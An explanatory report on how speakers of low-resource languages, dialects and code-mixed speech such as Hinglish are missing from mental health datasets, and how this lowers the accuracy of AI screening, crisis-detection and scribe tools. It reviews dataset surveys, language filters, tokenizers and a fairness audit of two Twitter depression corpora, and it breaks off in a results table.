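# Missing languages and dialects in mental health data, and what AI tools get wrong because of them

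## Mental health tools, the data they learn from, and the speakers at issue

Health services, researchers and technology companies use artificial intelligence to screen people for depression, look for signs of suicide risk, offer counselling by chat and write up clinical sessions. How well these tools handle a person's words depends on the text and speech used to train them. Most of that material comes from people who speak English, live in cities and post online. Speakers of smaller languages, regional dialects and mixed speech such as Hindi-English appear in it rarely or not at all.

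Clinical language data means the text or speech used to build or test health tools: patient notes, interviews, counselling chats, questionnaire answers, and the social media posts that researchers often use in their place. A corpus is a collection of text or speech assembled for research or for training a model. The target population is the people a tool is meant to serve, who may differ considerably from the people whose words are in the corpus. Coverage is the extent to which the corpus includes each group in that population in numbers large enough for training and testing.

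### Four kinds of tool

A screening classifier sorts text or speech into categories such as "depressed" and "not depressed". Developers usually take a model trained on data from the general population and adjust it on a much smaller clinical set. Berisha and Liss (2024) report in *Responsible development of clinical speech AI* that corpora for speech recognition, the software that turns speech into text, can run to hundreds of thousands of hours, while the largest clinical speech samples in the research they reviewed held tens to hundreds of minutes. The classifier also needs a label for each person, which may come from a clinician or from a form such as the PHQ-9, nine questions on which people rate their own depressive symptoms. Studies of social media often use a self-disclosure label, which marks a user as ill because a post says so ("I was diagnosed with depression"). No biological test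 for depression exists to check these labels against, so even a carefully labeled set contains some errors.

Older chatbots follow scripts that a clinician wrote. Newer ones run on a large language model (LLM), which is trained on very large amounts of text and can answer questions, classify text and converse. Real counselling transcripts are private, so developers often use role-played or machine-written dialogues instead. The model learns how people talk mostly from the web, so the mix of languages in its training data reflects the mix on the web. *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model* (Pundalik, Sawarkar and colleagues, 2025) puts the share of Indian languages in the training data of Meta's LLaMA at 0.01 per cent.

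Crisis detectors scan messages for signs that someone may be about to harm themselves, and pass urgent ones to a person or show a helpline number. They run on crisis text lines, on social platforms and inside chatbots. Some mostly check messages against a list of phrases. Others learn from posts that annotators have rated for risk, or from past helpline chats labelled with the counsellor's assessment of the danger. An English phrase list can't match a message in Bengali, and annotators can only rate posts in languages they can read.

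AI scribes, the newest AI tools in the consulting room, transcribe a session and then summarise it as a clinical note. Psychiatrists already use them, and one consultant describes doing so in Healthcare Today's promotional piece *Heidi saves our clinicians admin time* (2026). A scribe combines a speech recogniser trained on recorded voices with an LLM trained on text, so the recogniser's errors carry over into the summary. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the patient body Healthwatch England found scribes mistranscribing drugs and diagnoses. England's health service had 27 such products in use, none of them regulated as a medical device. Those errors occurred in a mostly English-speaking system, and speech is harder to recognise when a patient has an accent or is speaking a second language.

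### The speakers

A low-resource language is one with little digital text, labelled data or software, however many people speak it. Bengali has 242 million speakers, according to BehanBox's *The Biases And Blinkers Of Big Tech’s Language Models*, and technologists still class it as low-resource. In *Bhaasha, Bhāṣā, Zaban*, a survey of language technology in South Asia, Poria and Huang (2025) judge this by missing data and missing standard tests, not speaker numbers, and find even Hindi under-resourced. Weaver, Tofail and Karasz (2026), in *Tension, depression, and culture among women in rural Bangladesh*, give an example of a Bengali utterance, quoting a woman who says *buk dhorfor kore*, "my heart races".

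Some widely spoken languages are scarce in the data partly because people speak them far more than they type them, and because companies build first for the languages with the most paying users. Leki Choden, a technologist in Bhutan whom BehanBox interviewed, gives both reasons for the near-absence of Dzongkha, her country's national language. Aindriya Barua, who built a hate-speech detector for Indian languages, thinks that people now type enough in these languages to train a general model, but that nobody pays for labelled data for particular tasks. Mental health is one such task, and Poria and Huang list health among the fields where South Asian data are missing.

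A dialect is a regional or social variety of a language, with its own words, grammar or pronunciation. The border between dialect and language is often political. *A qualitative study of cultural concepts of distress among Rohingya refugees* records that refugees in Bangladesh describe insomnia as *gum zai no-fara*. A speaker of standard Bengali would recognise the first word, which is *ghum* in the standard form, but might struggle with the rest. Rohingya is close to Chittagonian, the speech of south-eastern Bangladesh, which many Bangladeshis call a dialect of Bengali and many linguists call a language. Software that supports "Bengali" may not support Rohingya or Chittagonian.

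In India, "tribal language" usually means the mother tongue of a community that the government recognises as a Scheduled Tribe. Santali, one of the largest, had more than seven million speakers in the 2011 census and has its own script, Ol Chiki. Its speakers greet one another with *johar*, a word they share with several neighbouring peoples.

Code-mixing is the use of two or more languages within one conversation or sentence. Hindi-English mixing is common and is called Hinglish. One social media post in the *PHINC* (2020) corpus reads "is seat me girne ka koi chance nhi hai" ("there is no chance of falling off this seat"). It uses the English words *seat* and *chance* with Hindi grammar.

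That post is also romanised text, meaning text written in Latin letters instead of the language's usual script, often with no fixed spelling. A message can be romanised without mixing languages. *Towards Sub-Word Level Compositions for Sentiment Analysis of Hindi-English Code Mixed Text* (2016) cites "bhut bdiya", which is entirely Hindi and means "very nice", with some vowels left out. The paper also lists four spellings of the word for "very" in its data: *bauhat*, *bohot*, *bahut* and *bhaut*.

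### One sentence, three programs

The message "mujhe bahut tension ho rahi hai, I can't sleep" is invented but ordinary, and means roughly "I'm under a lot of tension, I can't sleep". Before any mental health tool can assess it, or learn from messages like it, the text must pass through several pieces of software that were mostly designed for other purposes.

A tokenizer first cuts the text into pieces from a fixed list. Common English words usually stay whole, while unfamiliar strings break up. *Tension* and *sleep* will probably stay whole, and *mujhe* may not. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) compares piece counts for the posts in PHINC and their English translations. With the tokenizer behind OpenAI's GPT-4o, Hinglish took 1.61 pieces per word and English 1.36. At those rates, this nine-word message would take about fourteen pieces instead of twelve, which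 is a small handicap. Varied spelling does more harm, because *bohot* and *bahut* become different strings of pieces and the model has to learn that they mean the same thing. Worse, some spellings match English words. Barua points out that people type *hai* ("is") as "he", and *main* ("I") is already an English word.

The splitter can be a serious obstacle for a tribal language. The GPT-4o splitter broke Santali, written in its own script, into 13.7 times as many pieces as the same content in English. With a splitter that the Indian company Sarvam AI built for Indian languages, the ratio was 1.81, so the problem comes from the splitter's training and developers can fix it.

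Language filtering happens earlier, when somebody collects the training corpus. A program guesses the language of each web text and discards any it cannot identify with enough confidence. It may well discard the sample message, because the first six words would look the same in romanised Hindi and romanised Urdu, and the last three are English. *Improving Informally Romanized Language Identification* (Benton, Gutkin and colleagues, 2025) describes how such confidence cut-offs remove romanised text from large collections. On a test covering India's official languages, the best earlier systems identified nearly 99 per cent of sentences in native scripts but just over 80 per cent of romanised ones. Each of those sentences was in a single language, so the systems presumably do worse on mixed messages. Benton and colleagues cut the error by more than 60 per cent, chiefly by training on artificial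 text with realistic spelling variation.

Sometimes the exclusion is deliberate. Pundalik and colleagues built PARAM-1 specifically for Indian users, and used a language filter to sort its Hindi and English documents "to avoid the problem of code mixing". This kind of filtering removes text like the sample message.

Suppose the message still reaches a depression classifier trained on English posts. The classifier may well flag it, because "I can't sleep" closely matches one of the nine PHQ-9 items. But it can't use *bahut*, which carries the severity, and *tension* in English suggests a headache or an argument. If the writer had finished in Hindi as well, with *neend nahi aa rahi* ("sleep won't come"), the classifier would have had nothing to match. A large multilingual model would do much better, since it can usually translate the sentence, though mixing languages still lowers its accuracy.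 In *Indi-RomCoM*, Das, Parmar and colleagues (2026) had an LLM rewrite test questions into romanised mixtures of English and four Indian languages. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 68.7 per cent correct in English to 61.2 per cent on the heaviest mixture. None of the questions concerned mental health, and three of the 19 models have identical scores in every column, which looks like a copying error, so only the broad direction of the results is useful here.

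South Asian languages have adopted the English word *tension* as an idiom of distress, a community's customary way of expressing suffering, which may not match any diagnosis. Weaver and colleagues interviewed 60 women in northern Bangladesh who had all scored in the range for likely depression on a Bengali PHQ-9. *Tension* was their most common word for distress, covering bodily pain, worry and sleepless nights. Only one of the 60 had heard of *biṣaṇṇatā*, the Bengali clinical term for depression. *Understanding psychological distress among mothers in rural Nepal* reports that mothers there also use the English word, for "having many thoughts playing in your mind".

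The loanword also makes it harder to decide what counts as mixed. If *tension* is now a Hindi word, the message switches language only once, at the comma. Counts of code-mixed text depend on how such words are classified. In *Loanword or Switch?* (2026), a study of Kazakh and Russian, a simple rule based on the letters of the two languages flagged 27,628 Telegram messages as mixed, and a check by hand kept 460 of them.

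### Missed cases and where they come from

Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom a tool flags. The rest are missed cases. A false alarm is a person without the condition whom the tool flags. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, combines a classifier's sensitivity with the share of its flags that are correct, and is low if either is low.

Suppose 1,000 people use a screening tool and 100 of them are depressed. The tool flags 120 people, of whom 80 are depressed. It misses 20 cases and raises 40 false alarms, so its sensitivity is 80 per cent and its F1 is about 0.73. Now suppose that 90 of the depressed people wrote in English and 10 in Santali, and that the tool found 78 of the first group and 2 of the second. Its sensitivity is 87 per cent for English and 20 per cent for Santali, a gap that the overall figure of 80 per cent doesn't show. Ten people are also too few to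 estimate the Santali figure reliably, so coverage has to be good enough for testing as well as for training.

Three different faults can produce a result like that, and people often confuse them.

When a group is missing from the data, the model has no examples from it to learn from and testers have none to measure performance on, so failures go unnoticed until someone in the group uses the tool. The remedy is to collect data from that group.

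A dataset may include a group but label its members wrongly, and collecting more data by the same method then only adds more wrong labels. If the women in Weaver's study posted online, a researcher who searched for people disclosing a diagnosis of *biṣaṇṇatā* would find at most one of them and could easily label the other 59 as healthy. Machine labelling can produce similar errors. Nova Ahmed, a researcher in Bangladesh, told BehanBox that existing models often missed the emotion in translated interviews with young women in computing, and sometimes classified a whole account as positive because of how a sentence began.

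A group may also be present in the data and correctly labelled, but express distress in different words. The woman whose heart races also told the interviewers that one side of her chest constantly aches. A classifier tuned mostly on English posts about sadness and hopelessness can give her a low score, even if its training set included a handful of correctly diagnosed Bengali speakers, because the majority's vocabulary dominates what it learned. Such a group needs enough examples of its own, and probably a separate test.

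No single kind of study can tell these faults apart. Counting datasets by language shows which ones exist, but not who is in them. An audit of a single corpus can show who is in it and at what step others dropped out. Comparing how groups write about distress reveals differences in wording, which may or may not cause errors in a given tool. Controlled tests isolate the effect of language by giving a tool the same content in several languages. However, they rely on translation, often checked by back-translation (translating a text into another language and back), and translated sentences are tidier than what people type. Recording speakers directly provides real speech from people whose condition researchers have assessed, but usually only a small number of them. Field studies show what happens in actual use, where many causes are hard to separate. Calculations of who is missed turn error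 rates into numbers of people, and are only as good as the rates and population figures they use.

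## Counts of datasets by language

The most direct way to find the missing languages is to sort existing datasets by language. Four recent reviews make this possible, but each counted something different, so their totals are not directly comparable.

Bucur, Zampieri and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Multilingual Mental Disorders Detection from Social Media Data*, catalogued social media datasets in languages other than English. Their January 2026 update lists 108. They searched six publication databases for papers that combined the name of a disorder with "social media" and either "multilingual" or the name of a language, and found 405 studies. They excluded 215 that used English data or didn't mention the language, then read the rest and kept only those with new non-English data.

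In *Mental Health Disorder Detection Beyond Social Media*, Puspo, Bucur and colleagues (2026) covered text from outside social media, such as hospital notes, interview transcripts, essays and suicide notes. They searched up to June 2025, with queries in English. They excluded papers whose title or abstract mentioned social media, and datasets made up only of audio, video or numbers, which left 45 datasets.

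Mandal, Adhikary and colleagues (2025) selected 89 clinical datasets from 560 search results for *A Comprehensive Review of Datasets for Clinical Mental Health AI Systems*. They also accepted audio, video and brain recordings. Their table has a "Culture" column, which gives the country where researchers collected the data, but no language column.

*Large Language Models for Mental Health Prediction* (Bleuze, 2026) counts studies instead of datasets, and covers 201 papers from 2019 to 2024 that used an LLM to detect a mental health condition from real text. Its definition of an LLM includes BERT, a small Google model from 2018 that many researchers still adapt for classification. The review excludes preprints, papers not written in English, and work based only on machine-generated text.

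| Review | What it counted | Total | Most common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bucur and colleagues | Non-English social media datasets | 108 | Chinese 25, Arabic 11, Spanish 10 |
| Puspo and colleagues | Text datasets from outside social media | 45 | English 28, Chinese 8 |
| Mandal and colleagues | Clinical datasets of any kind | 89 | By country: United States 37, China 17 |
| Bleuze | Studies that used an LLM | 201 | English 153, Chinese 29 |

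Adding these totals would count some data twice. Three forum datasets, in Arabic, Japanese and Thai, are in both the first and second lists, and several sets of clinical interviews are in both the second and third.

### English by default

English accounts for 62.2 per cent of the datasets that Puspo and colleagues found, and Chinese for another 17.8 per cent. Among Bleuze's studies, the English share is higher, at 76.1 per cent. Bucur and colleagues excluded English, so their survey has no English total to compare with the 108 datasets it found in 25 other languages. Someone who reads only those two figures could easily think the field is more balanced than it is.

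Of the 153 studies on English data, 75 never name the language, and Bleuze had to infer it from the models and datasets they used. Only four of the 29 studies on Chinese leave it out. Researchers evidently think English needs no mention, and this habit distorts the counts of other languages too. If a paper analysed posts by Indian users with an English classifier and didn't name the language, Bleuze would probably have counted it as English, and Bucur and colleagues would have discarded it. Some Hinglish is probably in datasets that everybody calls English, and a count by declared language misses it.

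Of the 201 papers Bleuze covers, 32 have an author at an Indian institution, ten fewer than the United States. Yet none of the six languages for which Bleuze gives figures in the text is Indian. Convenience probably explains much of this. A student in Chennai can download an English corpus in minutes, whereas a clinical corpus in Tamil would need patients' consent, an ethics board's approval and a great deal of labelling by hand. Puspo and colleagues suggest these three burdens as reasons they found so little outside English and Chinese.

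The list of 89 clinical datasets that Mandal and colleagues found is just as lopsided. Of these, 57 contain text or speech, including 23 from the United States and 12 from China. None comes from India or any African country. The two datasets from Pakistan are video without text or sound, so they contain no language. Only one dataset in the table is about counselling, and it consists of 38 recordings of ten people in China.

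### Languages other than English

The number of datasets in a language depends only loosely on how many people speak it. In the appendix to their survey, Bucur and colleagues list nine datasets in Thai, eight in Bengali, seven in Brazilian Portuguese and six in Korean. French has one, which it shares with four other languages. Vietnamese, Finnish and Croatian have none. (The counts are a little unsteady: the survey's main text gives 11 Arabic datasets and the appendix has 13.)

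A few research groups can greatly increase a language's count. Three groups made six of the nine Thai datasets, two each. This is encouraging for languages with no datasets, because it suggests that a language needs interested researchers more than a huge online presence. Thai does have its own popular forum and mental health questionnaire, which helped.

Fourteen of the 108 datasets are in South Asian languages: eight in Bengali, three in Sinhala, two in Roman Urdu and one in Hindi-English. None are in Hindi in its own script, or in Tamil, Telugu, Marathi, Punjabi or Nepali. Bucur and colleagues name Hindi among the languages with no depression data.

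Fewer datasets are suitable for building a crisis detector. Seven of the eight Bengali datasets concern depression. The one on suicide has 1,700 Facebook posts, and the best classifier trained on it had an F1 of 0.61. Sinhala has a set of 300 posts on suicidal thoughts and a broader Sinhala-English corpus with a label for suicidal posts. Both Roman Urdu datasets cover only depression.

Some developers fill the gap with machine translation. Bucur and colleagues mention a project, not in their list, that translated English depression data into eight Indian languages. They also cite work in which automatic translation of suicide-related words into low-resource languages produced misspellings and lost cultural meaning. Translated data add a language to the count but include no text originally written in that language.

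### Mixed speech in the counts

The survey's main table has a row for code-mixing, which contains one dataset, from *Deep Learning Based Approach For Detecting Suicidal Ideation in Code-Mixed Hindi-English* (Agarwal and Dhingra, 2021). Agarwal and Dhingra explain that texts expressing suicidal thoughts in Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English, were not directly available, so they used software to convert 6,533 English Reddit posts into Hinglish. The 3,098 positive examples came from a forum called SuicideWatch, and the 3,435 negative ones came from forums such as Aww, Jokes and History.

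The resulting text doesn't look much like typed Hinglish. In one published example, the word for "want" is spelled *caahtaa*, a scholarly transliteration, where most people would type *chahta*. The topics and the way of talking about distress are still those of people who post in English on Reddit.

The reported scores are hard to interpret as well. IndicBERT, a model built for Indian languages, reached 98.54 per cent accuracy, but the same software produced all the test posts, and the paper describes no held-out data except those used to pick the best version of each model. The weakest classifier reached 51.2 per cent, which is worse than labelling every post "not suicidal" (52.6 per cent) and odd for a task as easy as telling a suicide forum from a jokes forum. The 98.54 per cent shows at most that a model can separate two kinds of converted Reddit post, not how it would handle a message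 from someone in Delhi.

Mixed-language text written by people appears in the list under other headings. The Filipino row includes 2,100 tweets, some in Taglish (Tagalog mixed with English), which annotators labelled by hand for suicidal thoughts. The two Roman Urdu sets hold about 3,000 Facebook posts and 25,000 tweets. Because romanised Hindi and Urdu look so alike, these sets may be the list's closest match to depression data for people who type in Hindi. *Detection of Suicidal Ideation in Code-Mixed Hindi-English Social Media Text* (2025), a conference paper, returns to Agarwal and Dhingra's task and is more recent than anything Bucur and colleagues list.

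Puspo and colleagues also class 6.4 per cent of their datasets as "code-mixed". That works out at three of the 45 (strictly 6.7 per cent), and hardly any of the data in those three is mixed speech.

The English-Spanish entry is the Life Corpus, which holds 102 posts about suicide. *Assessment of supervised classifiers for the task of detecting messages with suicidal ideation* (Acuña Caicedo, Gómez Soriano and Melgar, 2020) describes it as bilingual, which doesn't mean that individual posts mix the two languages. The posts come from social networks and forums, so the corpus arguably doesn't belong in a review of data from beyond social media. It is probably also the English-Spanish suicide corpus of 97 posts that Bucur and colleagues list, since the two share an author.

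Another entry is labelled "Spanish-Chilean", which seems to be a mistake. Even if it were correct, a regional variety of Spanish wouldn't count as code-mixing. The dataset comes from *Development of depression detection algorithm using text scripts of routine psychiatric interview* by Oh, Lee and colleagues (2024), who work at a hospital in Seoul. Two rows higher in the same table, a dataset of 133 people who spoke Spanish is marked as Korean, so somebody seems to have swapped the labels.

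The English-Chinese entry consists of 4,836 hospital discharge summaries. It comes from researchers in Taiwan, where doctors often write their notes in English with some Chinese mixed in, so this entry may really mix the two languages. Even then, the mixing would reflect how doctors write and reveal little about how patients talk.

At most one dataset in the code-mixed category therefore belongs there, and probably none records a patient's own mixed speech. The mistake matters because a developer who reads that 6.4 per cent of datasets are code-mixed might reasonably expect some to contain Hinglish or Spanglish.

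### Tribal, Indigenous and African languages

None of the three lists of datasets has an entry for a tribal language. Santali, Gondi and Bhili, three of the largest in India, are missing. The lists also omit Quechua, Māori, the Aboriginal languages of Australia, Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba and Amharic. Arabic is the only language with deep roots in Africa that appears. Puspo and colleagues state that their review found no datasets in low-resource languages.

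Bucur and colleagues checked each language in their paper against Ethnologue, a reference catalogue of the world's languages. Ethnologue classes all of them as "large" and "institutional", meaning that they have many speakers and that institutions beyond the speakers' own communities, such as schools and the media, keep them in use. Santali has millions of speakers and official recognition in India's constitution, so that label alone wouldn't exclude it, but a language can have both and still have no dataset.

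The survey includes Cantonese, Norwegian and Sinhala, which it classes as low-resource. Norwegian is the national language of one of the richest countries in the world, and the reported F1 scores on its two depression datasets are 0.97 and 0.98. The survey puts Hindi-English in the "mid to high" class, presumably because Hindi has a good deal of general text and labelled data. The classes are based on resources for language technology as a whole, so they are no guide to the mental health data available in a language.

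An earlier survey by Muskan Garg, published in 2024, covered mental health analysis in "low-resourced" languages. Bucur and colleagues say it discusses datasets in Thai, Bengali, Hindi, Japanese and Korean, none of which is a tribal language. They put Japanese in the top class in their own table.

Such data may still exist. Bucur and colleagues' search had the best chance of finding them, because it took its language names from a 2020 classification that covers more than 2,000 languages. But few databases accept a query that long, and the survey doesn't explain how it was divided. The search also required the phrase "social media", so it could have missed data on tribal languages, which their speakers mostly use aloud.

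The other searches put spoken languages at a similar disadvantage. Puspo and colleagues discarded audio-only datasets, so untranscribed interviews in Gondi couldn't have qualified. Mandal and colleagues accepted audio but searched for phrases like "Mental Health AI Datasets", which an anthropologist or a rural clinic would have no reason to use. Bleuze considered only papers written in English. Researchers have collected speech on depression in Nigerian Pidgin, but none of the three lists includes it. Mandal and colleagues included a study of Malay dialects in their table, but listed it only as a dataset of 53 people from "Malaysia".

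It is safe to conclude only that data in these languages have not reached the places where developers usually look. For a developer, the practical effect is much the same as if the data did not exist.

### Size, labels, dialects and use

Each dataset counts once, whatever its size. The smallest in Bucur and colleagues' list has 97 posts, and the largest has 26 million, in Korean, Japanese and English. Among the clinical datasets, one American set on schizophrenia covers 14 people, while another, on depression, anxiety and bipolar disorder, covers a million. Some entries are also described incorrectly. WorryWords is a list of 44,450 English words that people have rated for their association with anxiety, but Mandal and colleagues describe it as a clinical dataset with 44,450 participants.

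Large datasets often have the weakest labels. A program labelled the 26 million posts by searching for words from a list, and the best classifier then reached an F1 of 0.99, which it could do simply by relearning the list. At the other extreme, one Thai team asked Facebook users to fill in a Thai mental health questionnaire and ended up with 35 people. Only one of the 108 datasets, in Polish, used clinical interviews, for some of its 262 users. The best model reached 71 per cent accuracy on it, which is probably a better guide than the 0.99 to how such a tool would do with patients.

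Counts by language also don't show which dialects are covered. The Arabic row combines a dataset in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety, with tweets from Saudi Arabia and a corpus made in Cairo. People in Morocco and Iraq speak quite differently from people in either place, and a total of 11 or 13 doesn't show whether they are included. All the Portuguese datasets are Brazilian. The eight Bengali datasets are not broken down by region, so a team in Chittagong would have to check whichever files it could obtain to see whether anyone in them writes the way people there talk.

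Only 23 of the 108 datasets are free to download. Researchers have to ask the authors for another 15 and sign an agreement for four, and four more are closed because the material is too sensitive. For the remaining 62, the papers give no information about access. Five of the free datasets are South Asian: three in Bengali, one in Roman Urdu and the machine-made Hinglish one. Clinical data are harder to get. Only six of the 57 clinical datasets with text or speech are public, including WorryWords. Three of the six are from China, one is from Taiwan and two are in English.

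The counts are even less informative about the commercial LLMs behind many newer chatbots, because their developers don't publish inventories of their training text. A general model may have learned enough Hindi from the web to respond sensibly to a distressed message, though no Hindi depression dataset appears in any of these lists. It may also have trained on some of the 23 free datasets, in which case testing it on them would overstate its ability. A chatbot may still handle a language well when the count for that language is zero. But to measure how often it misses suicidal messages in a language with no datasets, such as Santali, an outside researcher would first have to collect the messages.

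## Audits of single corpora: who is in the data and who dropped out

A language can have several datasets while most of its speakers are in none of them. An audit determines who is in one corpus and compares them with the target population. It should also look for the step at which missing speakers dropped out, since a better language filter won't add people who have no phone to the corpus.

A hypothetical 35-year-old woman in a village in Jharkhand, in eastern India, speaks Santali at home, learned to read and write in Hindi, and has felt low and slept badly for months. Surveys give rough odds of someone like her getting through the first few steps to being included in a depression corpus.

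### From a phone to a public post

Interviewers for MoSPI, India's statistics ministry, visited 34,950 households between January and March 2025. MoSPI's *Results of Comprehensive Modular Survey* (2025) gives these percentages for people aged 15 and over:

| In the past three months | Rural women | Rural men | Urban women | Urban men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used a mobile phone | 76.3 | 89.5 | 86.8 | 95.0 |
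| Used the internet | 57.6 | 72.1 | 74.0 | 85.5 |
| Sent a message with an attachment | 50.9 | 67.2 | 65.8 | 79.1 |
| Own a mobile phone (at the time of the survey) | 48.4 | 80.7 | 71.8 | 90.0 |

More rural women use the internet than own a phone, so at least nine in a hundred go online without their own, presumably on a relative's. The gap is 39 points among those aged 15 to 24. A woman who borrows her brother's phone to watch videos counts as an internet user, but she is unlikely to write on it about wanting to die.

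The urban-rural gap in internet access looks much wider in the telecom regulator's figures than in the household survey. TRAI (2026) counted 126.8 internet subscriptions per 100 urban residents and 48.3 per 100 rural residents in March 2026, a ratio of 2.6 to 1, compared with about 1.2 to 1 for men and 1.3 to 1 for women in the household survey. The regulator counts connections, so a person with two numbers can be counted twice (Open Magazine, *India Adds 19.37 Million Internet Subscriptions in Three Months*, 2026). An auditor who treated subscriptions as people would attribute too much of a corpus's urban skew to rural people's lack of internet access.

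Access figures also go out of date quickly. Internet use among Indian women rose from 33.3 per cent in 2019–21 to 64.3 per cent in 2023–24, according to a summary of India's family health survey from the Consulate General of India, São Paulo (2026). Posts from 2020 therefore came from a much narrower group of Indian women than posts from this year would. Even so, 579 million Indians, 38 per cent of the population, were not active internet users in 2025, according to an industry estimate in Business Today (2026).

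People can be online without writing. The survey's question about attachments comes closest to measuring who writes, but a photo sent without a word counts, and the interviewers recorded what people said they could do without testing it. Factly's *Data* reports, from the same survey, that only 43.5 per cent of people aged 15 and over could send or receive an email. Neither figure measures who could describe distress in their own language. The woman in Jharkhand might send voice notes in Santali and type in Hindi. A text corpus would then contain only her Hindi, if it contained anything of hers, and an auditor would probably count her as a Hindi speaker.

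Researchers mostly collect data from platforms where posts are public, which leaves out private conversations such as those in family WhatsApp groups. Reddit, a large network of topic forums, is a common source. In a survey of 5,022 American adults in the first half of 2025, 26 per cent said they ever used Reddit, including about 40 per cent of graduates but only 15 per cent of people with no education beyond high school (Gottfried and Park, 2025, *Americans’ Social Media Use 2025*). Men and people under 30 used it more than women and older people. In Pew Research Center's 2026 survey, 21 per cent of city residents used X, formerly Twitter, compared with 14 per cent of rural residents. Respondents to the 2025 survey could answer only in English or Spanish, and its figures for Asian Americans cover only English speakers, so they don't show how many Bengali speakers in New York use Reddit.

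Less is known about where Reddit users outside the United States live, because posts don't carry a location. In *Identifying pandemic-related stress factors from social-media posts*, Thukral, Sangwan and colleagues (2020) searched nearly 275,000 posts from Reddit's depression and mental health forums for place names. Only 7 per cent mentioned a place. Of those, 49 per cent referred to the Americas, 29 per cent to Europe and 17 per cent to Asia, where well over half of the world's people live. These figures are a rough guide at best, because a place in a post needn't be the writer's home and the other 93 per cent of posts named no place.

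### Keyword and language filters

Researchers who build mental health corpora from public social media usually find posts by searching for set phrases. *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media* (Aguirre, Harrigian and Dredze, 2021) audited two Twitter corpora whose makers had searched for English patterns such as "I have been diagnosed with" followed by a disorder. The Hinglish sentence "doctor ne bola depression hai" ("the doctor said it's depression") reports a diagnosis and uses the English word, but it would not match that pattern. A search for the word *depression* alone would find it, but would also return unrelated posts, such as weather reports about depressions over the Bay of Bengal.

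The makers of both corpora also filtered for English accounts. A filter applied to whole accounts can remove more than one applied to single posts. If a student writes 60 per cent of her tweets in English and the rest in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, a rule that keeps only accounts at least three-quarters English deletes all her tweets. A rule applied to each tweet keeps her in the corpus but removes the Hinglish she uses with her friends.

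Filters also make mistakes, and tests by Benton and colleagues showed that they make far more on romanised text. A filter that mistakes a romanised Hindi post for Urdu removes it from the Hindi corpus and adds noise to the Urdu one.

With dialects the difficulty starts earlier, because a language identifier can only assign languages on its list. If it was trained on Bengali but not Chittagonian, it will either label a Chittagonian post as Bengali or reject it for low confidence. The writer is then either recorded under Bengali or left out, and the finished corpus doesn't show which, since collectors seldom publish what the filter removed.

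Minimum-post requirements also exclude people. In one of the corpora, Aguirre and colleagues kept only users with at least 100 tweets, so that the classifier had enough text per person. That is sensible for testing a classifier, but it removes people who post occasionally, who may well include many of those who share a phone.

### Who gets the label

A corpus built from self-reported diagnoses labels people as depressed only if they have a diagnosis and are willing to announce it. Groups differ in both, and the differences multiply. Suppose two groups each have 10,000 depressed users on a platform. In group A, half have a diagnosis and one in 50 of those posts about it, which yields 100 labelled users. In group B, a tenth have a diagnosis and one in 200 of those posts about it, which yields five, a twentieth as many.

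Those rates are made up, but they illustrate real differences. Aguirre and colleagues cite earlier research in which Black and Hispanic Americans were less likely than White Americans to receive treatment for depression, and they warn that attitudes toward discussing mental illness affect who discloses it.

Relying on self-disclosure also puts depressed people in the healthy group. For the two Twitter corpora, reviewers checked each disclosure and removed those that weren't genuine, but they couldn't confirm the diagnoses or spot depressed users who hadn't disclosed. The comparison users came from a random pool and were matched to the depressed users by inferred age and gender. Aguirre and colleagues quote a conservative estimate that 8.1 per cent of American adults have major depression at any given time. At that rate, about 38 of the 475 "healthy" users in the smaller corpus were depressed.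 The true number is probably higher, because the matching made this group mostly female and surveys find depression nearly twice as common in women.

In communities where people rarely disclose depression, more depressed people end up among the controls, and the classifier learns to treat their way of writing as healthy.

### An audit of two Twitter corpora

The smaller of the two corpora, CLPsych, contains tweets from 2008 to 2013 by 950 users, half of whom had disclosed a depression diagnosis. Multitask has 2,800 users, split the same way. It includes part of CLPsych, so the two don't provide independent evidence.

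Nobody had measured how common depression was among Twitter users, so to see who was missing from the data, Aguirre and colleagues estimated the expected demographics by combining a survey of who used Twitter in the United States with two national surveys of depression. Twitter had about as many men as women, and about 60 per cent of its users were White. In one depression survey, which used the PHQ-9, depression was 1.89 times as common in women as in men and did not differ significantly by race. In the other, which used psychiatry's standard diagnostic criteria, depression was 1.86 times as common in women as in men and 1.25 times as common among White Americans as among the other groups. On those figures, a representative set of depressed Twitter users would be about 65 per cent female and, depending on the depression survey, 60 to 65 per cent White.

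The CLPsych and Multitask corpora both contained more women and more White users than expected. Hispanic users were the most underrepresented, and the training portion of CLPsych had no Hispanic men. Multitask is almost three times as large as CLPsych and has a stronger bias against minorities, so collecting more data by the same method increased the bias.

The original files contained no information about race, so Aguirre and colleagues used software that inferred it from the words in each person's tweets. In tests, the software was right 82.3 per cent of the time. Errors at that rate matter most for small groups. In a corpus of 1,000 users, 50 of them Hispanic, software that recognised 82 per cent of the Hispanic users would find 41 of them. If it also mislabelled 5 per cent of the other 950 as Hispanic, it would add about 48 more, and most of the users labelled Hispanic would not be Hispanic.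 To limit such errors, the main analysis included only people whose race and gender the software had inferred with more than 95 per cent confidence. But this additional filter drops anyone whose writing doesn't fit a single group's pattern.

The team also recovered the names of 622 CLPsych users, with permission, and used other software to guess race and gender from the names. This reversed part of the earlier result, with Black and male users now over-represented and White and female users under-represented. Hispanic users were scarce whichever method the team used, so that finding is fairly reliable. The earlier finding that White users were over-represented in CLPsych is much less so.

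The team then trained a simple statistical model on each corpus, using word counts, word categories and topics, and calculated F1 scores by group. There were so few Asian, Black and Hispanic users that the team merged them as "people of color". In the table below, the "survey mix" column shows scores for Multitask after the team changed its make-up to match the survey based on diagnostic criteria. Matching the PHQ-9 survey gave nearly the same scores. The last column shows scores for Multitask with groups of equal size.

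| Group | CLPsych | Multitask | Multitask, survey mix | Multitask, equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Women of colour | 0.41 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| White men | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Men of colour | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

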